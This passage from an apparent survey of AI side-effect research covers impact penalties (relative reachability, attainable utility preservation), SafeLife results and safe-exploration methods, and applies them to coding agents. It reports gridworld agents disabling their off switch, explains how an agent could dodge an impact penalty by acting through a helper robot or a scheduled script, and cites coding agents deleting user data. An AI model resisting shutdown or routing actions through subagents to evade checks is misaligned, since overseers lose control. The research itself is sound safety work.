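
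Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to rewarding an agent for as long as its task stays done. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore the harm that the finished task does. Many tasks have no single finished state. And the ongoing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

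Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of offsetting by cause. The agent should undo effects that were a means to the task, such as the open door, and preserve those that were its purpose, such as the intact vase on the belt. That seems right, but it requires a model of what causes what, and they sketch the method only for tasks with one clear goal state.

### Rewarding the agent for tasks it could still do

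A designer can instead reward the agent for keeping options open. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues added a reward for being able to complete a possible future task, such as putting flowers in the vase. A penalty on irreversibility is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the starting state.

On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere. For example, it could take food from a person to keep future tasks involving the food possible. The solution was to compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing so far and now attempts the same future task. If the real agent would need n steps and the imaginary one m steps, the reward for that task is γ raised to the larger of n and m. With γ at 0.9 and m at 2, an agent that could finish in 2 steps gets 0.81, and so does one that could finish in 1, because it has to wait for the imaginary agent. An agent that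 has made the task harder, so that it needs 5 steps, gets 0.59. The agent therefore loses reward by closing off options and gains none by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway.

Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes any reason to interfere when every action has a predictable result. In that case, the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Their proof doesn't cover environments where chance affects the results.

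### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues started from the fact that designers correct their mistakes. If a factory robot has the wrong reward, its owners can fix the reward, but that helps little once the robot has wrecked the machinery. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has specified that goal yet. The researchers hypothesised that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one.

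*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) uses a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function with its own Q-values. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them. The penalty for action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The agent divides this by the total it could attain after doing nothing:

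scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Its reward is then R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing the agent could attain 10 on the first and 6 on the second. The penalty is divided by the sum of these values, 16. An action that would leave the agent able to attain 10 and 0 has a penalty of 0 + 6, or 6/16 after scaling. An action that would leave it able to attain 10 and 12 also has a penalty of 6/16, although it doubles what the agent could attain on the second goal without reducing what it could attain on the first.

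#### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability would ignore an action that only increases what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues penalise such an action because gaining ability can also make an agent harder to correct. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leads to shutdown, after which it can't achieve any goal. Disabling the switch therefore makes it more able to achieve almost any goal. A penalty on any change in ability would heavily penalise this action, which a penalty on losses alone would permit.

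The experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled its off switch when it was penalised only for decreases, but not when it was penalised for any difference. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes. An agent that sets up a nightly backup becomes better able to pursue many goals that depend on the data, and AUP penalises it for that improvement.

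The measured difference between acting and doing nothing also depends on whether the comparison uses rollouts. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is "being switched on", worth 1 per step with a discount of 0.996. An agent that disables its off switch can attain 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and attain 249, so the difference is only 1. If the comparison runs forward to the shutdown, the difference is about 250.

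#### The link to reversibility

AUP never asks whether the agent can undo an action, but there is a mathematical connection. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved that if the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the attainable totals in the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

for any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount of 0.97 and two steps each way, the largest possible difference is about 2, while an irreversible change could make a difference of up to 33. An action that the agent can quickly undo therefore never carries a large penalty. The reverse doesn't hold, as an irreversible action gets a small penalty if none of the auxiliary goals depends on what it destroyed.

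### The gridworld results

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny worlds in which an agent moves around a grid for at most 20 steps. Each world had one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner for good
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing about
- Correction: disabling the off switch
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a belt and then putting it back
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a worker

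The agent used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The researchers also tested versions of AUP with one design choice changed, along with relative reachability and an agent with no penalty.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
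| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The failures match the theory well. Agents that compared with the starting state interfered, those that compared with inaction offset their own effects, and those that counted only losses kept themselves switched on. The version without a model couldn't simulate the coming shutdown, so it also disabled the off switch.

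The last row reflects design choices more than a weakness of reachability. The version of relative reachability tested used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains.

The most surprising result was that only five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate in the Options world, even though random goals have nothing to do with crates or corners. Wedging a crate in a corner apparently interferes with many goals at once.

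These worlds had at most a few dozen states and one thing the agent could break. The full version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of what each action would do.

### SafeLife

The 2020 experiments by Turner and colleagues used a much larger setting, a game called SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Small disturbances can spread, and the worlds have billions of possible states. The agent earned reward either for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. It earned nothing for green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the pattern that would have formed without the agent.

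Random goals like the earlier ones would have taken far too long to learn in a world this size, so the researchers generated a single auxiliary goal automatically. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this meaningless goal, then another 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

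The main baseline was an agent trained without a penalty, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Most results cover four sets of eight random worlds, with five training runs per set.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells nearby | Slightly higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
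| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove cells | About equal | About 75% |

A third agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In the static tasks, it generally did well on side effects but earned less reward, because this crude penalty was as large for harmlessly moving a crate as for real damage. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

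AUP therefore worked in a complex world without anyone telling the agent what to protect. However, the researchers tested the agents on the same worlds they had trained them in, so the numbers deserve some caution. When they reran the first task with fresh sets of worlds, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, up from 28% the first time. Encouragingly, every version of AUP still did less damage than PPO in a separate test with a new world in every episode.

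No one fully understood why the penalty worked, either. In the small gridworlds, more auxiliary goals meant fewer side effects. In SafeLife, one goal worked well but four or eight did worse, which Turner and colleagues said surprised them. They also pointed out that the penalty shapes only the agent's final behaviour, so the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

### Evasion through a helper

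An impact penalty depends on what the agent itself does and could do, so an agent can avoid the penalty by acting through another agent. Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier co-written a paper on low-impact AI, explored this loophole in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, an agent wants to reach a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. The agent builds a second robot and programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the first agent would like done. Building the robot doesn't change how quickly the agent could walk to the red button, so the penalty is zero. From then on the agent does nothing, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline, while the second robot acts without restriction.

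The inaction baseline makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The agent can still avoid a penalty on gains by giving up control of the helper, because power that it can't direct doesn't count as its own. It can't avoid a penalty on losses this way, because an agent that gives its legs to a helper loses the ability to walk. Relative reachability is therefore harder to evade than AUP, whose penalty on gains is supposed to limit the agent's power.

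Armstrong objects to fixing this problem by counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own, because nobody can define a helper in advance. For example, the agent could roll a boulder towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have chosen to do.

In the comments, one reader argued that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish a helper from a person, and that a robust measure would have to include specific facts about the environment. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. But the SafeLife experiments didn't test for helpers, so they are not evidence against the objection.

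Coding agents can already act through subagents and scripts. In Kudish's case, a subagent deleted the home directory. An agent can also write a script that deletes old files every night, without the agent making a tool call for each deletion. A gate that scores only the main agent's calls would miss both kinds of deletion. This is easier to fix for software than for Armstrong's robots, because an operator can send subagents' calls through the same gate and treat scheduling a script the same as running it.

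### Whose options the penalty protects

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all measure what the agent could still do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward as depending on the agent's own ability to complete possible tasks. The agent's abilities serve as a proxy for what people could still do, and often a poor one. If an agent changes the password to a customer's account and keeps the new one, the customer can't log in, but the relative reachability penalty is zero because the agent can still reach every state.

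Distance causes a similar problem. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner conceded that AUP would never penalise an agent for breaking vases on the other side of the planet, because those vases don't affect what the agent can attain. He said he cared mainly about stopping very capable agents from accumulating power, and thought preventing smaller side effects was hopeless without that. This priority helps explain AUP's design, but most of the damage today's coding agents do comes from smaller side effects.

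For groups of agents, *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes protecting a different set of options, a supervisor's ways to intervene. Its open questions include whether a growing system has removed one of these ways or all of them. The proposal is closer to what an operator needs, but so far it is a research agenda.

### Which losses matter

An average over all states gives each state the same weight. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that a measure needs some information about what things mean, because a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that counting options already separates the two, since hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. Koen Holtman then asked about a machine that has to drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. He doubted that counting lost options could reproduce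 people's judgments about this choice. Krakovna answered that she hadn't meant to rule out information about meaning. She agreed that designers probably need it, though an agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner also accepted that choices between cats and pigeons depend on values.

Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where an agent chooses between reactions and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The agent picks the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is highly toxic and the alternative would release a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because a high enough penalty makes the plant shut down. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

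A designer can weight the states or choose auxiliary goals to reflect what people value. But the designer then has to write part of the list that impact penalties were meant to replace. That may be acceptable for an office agent, since a company knows that its customer database matters more than its temporary files.

### Setting the weight

The agent ignores the penalty if the weight λ is too low and does nothing if it is too high. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could attain nothing on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, which left a net reward of 1 − λ. At the default weight of 0.67, the agent still gained 0.33 by finishing, but at weights above 1 it never finished. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving at the highest weights.

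Turner, posting as TurnTrout, argued that four numbers are enough to set the level of permitted impact so that the agent's first plan is reasonable and not catastrophic. In practice, the designer starts with a strict penalty and relaxes it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful penalty weights may be narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in steps could then skip that range and go from an idle agent to a dangerous one.

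Both can be right, depending on how much worse the bad plan is. Take the earlier shortcut, worth 10 − 0.4λ, and suppose the detour now closes off three of the ten states, making it worth 8 − 0.3λ. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent takes the detour only if λ is between 20 and about 26.7. A designer who starts with λ at 64 and keeps halving it sees the agent do nothing at 64 and 32, then take the shortcut at 16.

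If the detour does only a tenth as much damage as the shortcut, it is worth 8 − 0.04λ. The useful range of λ then runs from about 5.6 to 200, so repeatedly halving λ can't skip over it. Starting with a high λ and halving it is therefore sound when disastrous plans have far more impact than useful ones. It gives little protection when an ordinary cleanup and a disastrous one look almost the same, as they did to several of the agents that destroyed data in 2026.

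### What followed

Later researchers have mostly used these ideas as parts of other systems. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines five objectives in strict order of priority, including deference to humans, truthfulness and low impact. The low-impact objective uses a version of AUP adapted to agents with incomplete information. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from separate evaluators and adjusts the weight according to observed losses. Other researchers, in robotics and elsewhere, pursued reversibility more directly by training agents to reset their surroundings or to recognise irreversible steps.

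### From gridworlds to tool calls

Nobody can compute relative reachability for an agent with a shell, because the formula requires the reachability between every pair of states. A folder of 300 files, each either present or deleted, already has 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. AUP doesn't require a list of states, but in SafeLife the agent practised for a million steps to learn a single auxiliary goal, which no company would allow on its live systems.

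Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a set of representative states instead of every possible state. For a coding agent, this could be a short list of things the principal may want to do later, such as restoring last night's database, redeploying the previous release or letting every customer log in. Before a risky call, a check could compare which of these would still be possible afterwards with which would be possible if the agent did nothing. Deleting PocketOS's volume would have failed this check because it removed both the database and its ordinary backups. Such a list also protects people's options directly, so an agent that kept a customer's password to itself would fail because that customer could not log in.

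The result of such a check depends on its baseline. If it compares a repository with how it looked when the agent started, it counts a colleague's new commits as damage, which gives the agent a reason to remove them. Restoring the whole saved file had this effect in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment, where it erased the colleague's edit every time. Comparing with what would have happened without the agent avoids this problem. But an agent that stops halfway through restructuring a database may leave it unusable, so a rollout that assumes the agent does nothing after its next call would rate each necessary step as a disaster. The check would have to judge the remaining plan as a whole.

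A scale with a few fixed classes can also be insensitive to magnitude. Waghmare and Sufi's R4 covers both a command that overwrites one value and a command that overwrites a million. Once a user has authorised an irreversible change, the label gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller change. Counting what each command would affect, or listing the future tasks it would prevent, distinguishes the two.

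A comparison also needs a sensible level of detail. Every command changes timestamps and logs, so an agent that compared two complete copies of a machine would find differences after almost anything it did. Lindner and colleagues describe this problem more generally. If small actions change everything downstream, a penalty on all differences stops the agent from acting, and a weaker penalty can't distinguish a change in the weather from a hurricane.

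The experiments also didn't test the hardest part of the job, which is predicting what an action will do. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing, and Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents a perfect model of the whole gridworld. A language-model agent has to work out a command's effects from documentation, file listings and general knowledge. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly examined this ability when evaluating agents, for example by having a second model imitate the tools so that risky calls do no harm. Relative reachability would also fail if the agent were mistaken about a command's target, as GPT-5.6 was about `$HOME`.

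## Learning to avoid states that cannot be left

Impact penalties such as relative reachability and AUP do little to prevent the damage an agent does while it is learning. Researchers in *safe exploration* work on this problem. They want an agent to learn by trial and error while avoiding states that are harmful or that it cannot leave. This is difficult because an agent usually finds out which states those are by entering them.

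### Why trial and error needs second chances

Exploration algorithms typically give the agent a bonus reward for actions it has seldom tried. Many are proven to find a good policy eventually, but the proofs assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that researchers present this as a harmless technical assumption although it rarely holds in practice. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again, and a skier who tries an unknown slope may end up in a valley without a lift.

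Averages also mislead when a mistake ends the run. Suppose a delivery robot earns 2 per trip on a shortcut that destroys it 1% of the time, or 1 per trip on a safe road. The shortcut looks nearly twice as good per trip, with an average of 1.98. But a robot that always takes it earns only 198 on average before it is destroyed, while a robot on the safe road passes that total on its 199th trip and keeps earning. The tutorial *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the average over many separate runs can differ from the average along one long run. The second average is the relevant one for an agent working on a company's live database, because there is only one run.

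*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here, so every method needs a further assumption. Some researchers assume that the agent can recover from any error, some give it advance knowledge of the dangers, and some let it ask for help.

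The scoring method can also hide the problem. If researchers compare the agent with the best policy starting from its current state, an agent in "Hell" gets a perfect score, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

### Exploring only where a return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return home. A policy is *δ-safe* if the agent can be recalled at any moment and then switch to a return policy that gets it home with probability at least δ, a threshold the designer chooses. With δ set to 0.98, the helicopter could land safely at least 98% of the time, whenever the experimenter decided to stop.

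The definition applies to whole policies because the same action can belong to one policy that returns and another that doesn't. It also requires a return policy that the agent could choose with what it knows. If an agent is certain that one of two routes leads back but doesn't know which, it shouldn't set out. The planning definition of reversibility doesn't account for this uncertainty.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The agent plans with its average estimate of how the world behaves, then subtracts a penalty at each step for its uncertainty about that step. Any policy that meets this condition is provably δ-safe, though the agent also rejects some safe policies.

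The test of the method used a simulated rover exploring a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. The score was how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
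| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious constrained rover learned more than twice as much. The best score came at a safety level that allows up to a 30% chance of never getting home, a risk few rover owners would accept. Without the uncertainty penalty, the rover did as badly as with no constraint, even at a safety level of 0.98.

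*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later gave similar guarantees with less computation. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent needs to know how likely each possible environment is. The rover got these probabilities from existing terrain maps, but nobody has a comparable map of a company's software.

### A second policy that returns to the start

An agent without a map can try to learn the way back. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together:

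1. A forward policy learns the task, and a reset policy learns to return to the starting state.
2. Before the agent takes an action that the forward policy proposes, it checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the estimated probability of getting back.
3. If the value is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. This is an *early abort*.
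4. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person restores the environment by hand. This is a *hard reset*.

The agent can explore further as its reset policy improves. One network's estimate may be badly wrong in an unfamiliar state, so Eysenbach and colleagues normally trained 20 and aborted if any gave a value below the threshold. With a single network, an agent learning to push a puck failed at the task and still needed many hard resets.

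In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening training. The researchers then used five simulated robot tasks, three of which had states the robot couldn't leave. In one, a puck could slide out of reach, and in the other two, a running robot could fall off a cliff. The puck-pushing agent earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half the hard resets. One of the runners earned more reward than with ordinary training, with about a tenth of the hard resets.

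That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because ordinary training does a hard reset after every episode, even when the robot isn't stuck. A fairer test is to change only the threshold. On the puck task, a stricter threshold cut hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. Their method also treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Still, the idea of checking that a way back works before relying on it also applies to software. Grigorev's nightly job, which rebuilds a database from the latest backup, does this without any learning.

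### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An agent might also learn what is reversible from recordings, without practising each reversal. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) compares dropping a glass with dropping a rubber ball. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, but the ball bounces back up, so over many recordings neither of its positions reliably comes first. When two states almost always appear in the same order, that is a sign that the change between them is irreversible.

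Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define an action's *degree of reversibility*, φ, as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state before it. Since φ is hard to compute, they estimate *precedence* instead. For two states x and y that appear in the same run, ψ(x, y) is the probability that y comes after x. The estimated reversibility of action a in state s is then

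φ̄(s, a) = expected value of ψ(s′, s)

where s′ is the state that follows the action. The estimate is near 0.5 if the old state comes after the new one as often as before it, and 0 if the old state never comes back.

To train the estimator, a program picks two observations from nearby moments in a run and shuffles them, and a neural network predicts which came first. The recording shows the true order, so nobody has to label the data. The designer then sets a threshold for calling a step irreversible and uses it in one of two ways. *Reversibility-aware exploration* subtracts a penalty from the reward when a step is irreversible, while *reversibility-aware control* rejects an irreversible action and draws another until one passes.

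Grinsztajn and colleagues tested these methods in three main settings:

- In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. With a suitable threshold, random actions filtered by reversibility-aware control kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps. Two standard learning methods, DQN and M-DQN, managed at most 1,152 and 2,801.
- In Turf, the agent can cross grass, which spoils it, or follow a path. An agent with the filter spoiled no grass during its training, though it learned more slowly. But the estimator had first learned from a random policy's runs, which must have spoiled some.
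- In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. Only about 1% of actions are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that half the levels require at least one. A ban would have made those levels impossible.

#### A worked example with deleted files

Suppose an agent can move a file to the trash and can always restore it. Each recorded run contains three observations. If the agent restores the file, the observations are folder, trash, folder. Pairing the trash observation with each folder observation gives one pair in each order, so the estimate from that run is 0.5. If the agent leaves the file in the trash, the observations are folder, trash, trash. The folder comes first in both pairs, so the estimate is 0. Over many runs, the estimated reversibility is half the share of runs in which the agent restored the file.

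Suppose the designer treats anything below 0.1 as irreversible.

| What the recordings contain | Runs in which the file came back | Estimate | Verdict | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to trash, often restored | 60% | 0.30 | Reversible | Reversible |
| Moves to trash, seldom restored | 2% | 0.01 | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Permanent deletions | 0% | 0 | Irreversible | Irreversible |
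| Permanent deletions in a test system that puts the file back | 100% | 0.50 | Reversible | Irreversible in live use |

The second row is wrong because the agent seldom had a reason to restore the file. The same error would occur with many undo functions in software, since people use them only after a mistake. Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that the estimate is always at least half the chance that the recorded policy returns to the old state. A low estimate therefore shows that this policy rarely goes back, even though the agent may be able to.

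The conclusion that no policy could go back relies on the assumption that the recorded policy tries every action in every state with probability at least ρ. If an action can be undone with certainty within K steps, its reversibility estimate then has a lower limit of ρᴷ/2. With ρ at 0.1 and a three-step undo, the limit is 0.0005, so an estimate of 0.01 doesn't rule out the undo. For an agent that can type any shell command, ρ is far smaller, which makes the limit too low to be useful.

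The error in the last row is more dangerous. The test system restored the file after each deletion, and the recording included the restoration as part of the run. An agent trained on these recordings would treat permanent deletion as safe, then delete a live file that nobody restores. The same could happen if the recordings came from administrators who could restore files but the deployed agent could not.

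A routine can also look irreversible when it isn't. If an agent always runs its tests before it writes a report, the two steps only ever appear in that order, although nothing prevents the agent from testing again. Grinsztajn and colleagues recognise this risk and rely on policies that keep changing and act partly at random, but a deployed agent that follows a fixed routine doesn't meet those conditions.

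*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only events close together in time and for using the same threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running count of how often the agent returns to a state within K steps, and adds an explicit rollback. The count can cover returns that take more steps, but the resulting rate would still be only 2% for the seldom-restored file.

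### Handing control to a recovery policy

An agent often does not need to return all the way to the start, and doing so may undo useful work. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a recovery policy that only has to reach a nearby safe state. The policy steers the agent away from *violations*, which are events the designer has forbidden, such as hitting a wall or toppling a block. A violation need not be irreversible, although in these experiments it always ended the episode.

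The researchers first collected examples of violations under controlled conditions, for instance by steering the agent into obstacles. A network called a safety critic learned from these examples to estimate the chance of a future violation, with less weight on violations further in the future. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

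The task policy then has to learn from an action it didn't choose. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the outcome as if the agent had taken the action the task policy proposed, so that the policy could connect its proposals with their results. Without this step, the agent rarely completed its task. For a language-model agent, a gate's rejection message similarly connects the proposed action with its result.

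Recovery RL compares its method with five earlier safety methods on six simulated tasks. Four are navigation tasks, and in the other two a robot arm pulls a block from among others. Each method's score is its number of successes divided by its number of violations. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a physical surgical research robot steering around obstacles, it scored 3 times higher, with three runs of each method.

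This ratio isn't a good guide when violations are permanent. A method with 200 successes and 10 violations scores higher than one with 20 successes and 2 violations, but it does five times as much damage. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that their agent also had fewer violations than the others, though it still had some.

Performance fell sharply without prior training on the collected violations, although 1,000 recorded steps were enough to do well on one of the block tasks. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery had failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human where recovery is hard to learn.

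*SafeExplorer* (2026) examines what happens when recovery is unreliable. Its recovery policies are trained in simulation from randomised failure positions, but the one for a simulated robot called Ant does not recover reliably. While learning, the robot may also get into harder positions than the ones the designer chose, such as lying face down instead of face up. A script for restoring databases could have the same weakness if its developer tested it only on tidy databases, never on one that an agent had left half changed.

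### Asking a person for a reset

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, built an agent that asks for a reset itself, so nobody has to watch it train. They call a state irreversible if the agent can't get back to the start from it. A person can still reset it, for example by picking up a mug that the robot has pushed out of reach. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, most of these states would be R3 (hard to recover), not R4.

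The agent learns to recognise irreversible states from labels that a person provides at each reset. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck, so the person only has to find the first such state in a run. They check the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps takes about ten checks.

A classifier trained on these labels identifies irreversible states during learning, and entering one earns the agent less than the lowest ordinary reward, so it learns to avoid them. The agent also asks for a reset when the classifier estimates a less than 0.5 probability that the current state is reversible. By then the agent is probably already stuck, which is soon enough to ask for help with a mug but too late for a deleted database. To avoid deleting the database, the agent would have to apply the classifier to the predicted result of an action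 before taking it.

| Simulated task | How the agent gets stuck | Labels used | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falls into a trench | 3,260 | Every 500 steps |
| Moving a mug on a table | Drops it outside the boundary | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Drops it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | Flips onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Earlier safety methods would have needed a label for every step, which means 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for the runner. On the mug and peg tasks, the agent needed up to 15 times fewer resets than earlier methods, including Leave No Trace and a version of reversibility-aware exploration. Those two methods used no labels, however, so labeling partly offset the human work that Xie and colleagues saved on resets.

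The classifier also didn't quite learn reversibility. In the maze, it marked the route to the goal as reversible and everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. This helped the agent stay on the route, but it would mislead an operator who wanted to know which actions could be undone.

Xie and colleagues proved that a policy trained with an accurate classifier performs close to the best policy, but the guarantee is only useful if the classifier is extremely accurate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100 in total. If the classifier is off by as little as 0.01, the proof only limits the loss to 200, which is more than the agent could lose.

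### What a mentor can guarantee

Theorists have tried to establish when asking for help is enough. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that earlier results without outside help assumed that the agent knew a safe policy from the start, received periodic resets and could observe the safety costs. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues drops all of these and also requires the agent to earn reward as well as stay safe. It relies on four main assumptions:

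- When the agent asks, a mentor shows what they would do in the current state.
- What the mentor does in one state works almost as well in a similar one. The possible difference grows in proportion to the distance between the states.
- The agent observes the whole state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is not too complex.

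The agent has a default learning algorithm that proposes an action. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also occasionally asks at random so that the default algorithm keeps learning.

Over T steps, the agent's *regret* is how much less reward it expects to earn than the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the mentor would have gone to "Heaven" and the agent goes to "Hell", the regret counts every step after that. Plaut and colleagues proved that the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than roughly

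T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both shrink towards zero. The agent gradually becomes self-sufficient without resets, and they believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with infinitely many states and permanent errors.

The guarantee is weak for complicated problems. Ignoring constants, the formula allows questions on about 3% of steps when there is one dimension and the agent takes a million steps. With ten dimensions and the same number of steps, it allows them on about 53%, and the share falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. Describing a company's files and databases would take far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that recognising unfamiliar states reliably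 is still an open problem.

The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. The theory assumes that the mentor shows the same carefully chosen action whenever the agent asks. That is a lot to expect, given how rarely Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command.

The algorithm asks when a situation is unfamiliar and never estimates reversibility, so it would ask about a harmless new command and might go ahead with a familiar deletion. In the earlier rule for when to ask, unfamiliarity raises the chance of a mistake, p, and reversibility determines how bad the mistake would be. An agent that considered both could skip questions about new actions that are easy to undo.

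### Where a software agent could learn what is irreversible

An agent can learn which actions are permanent from failures, from simulation or from knowledge that others already have. The robot experiments relied mainly on simulated failures, but software agents have trouble learning from both simulation and failure. In the mug task, someone can put the mug back and training continues. An agent that learned about databases by deleting live ones would have to delete enough of them to see a pattern, and its customers would have to accept the losses.

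Developers can train language models on mistakes made in a simulation, where an agent can delete a copy of a database thousands of times. But the agent learns what is permanent in the simulation, which may differ from what is permanent in real use. A simulation that copied only Railway's dashboard, where customers could undo a deletion, would have wrongly taught the agent that it could also undo deletions made through the API. A simulation would also have to include colleagues who build on a change and customers who read a message, and developers are most likely to leave these out.

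Language-model agents have a large advantage over the robots in these experiments. They start with knowledge from manuals, forum posts and other people's accounts of disasters, so a model can know that a forced push discards commits without ever having run one. But this knowledge is general and may be out of date, so the agent still has to check details such as where `$HOME` currently points and whether last night's backup works.

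## Judging reversibility before a tool call

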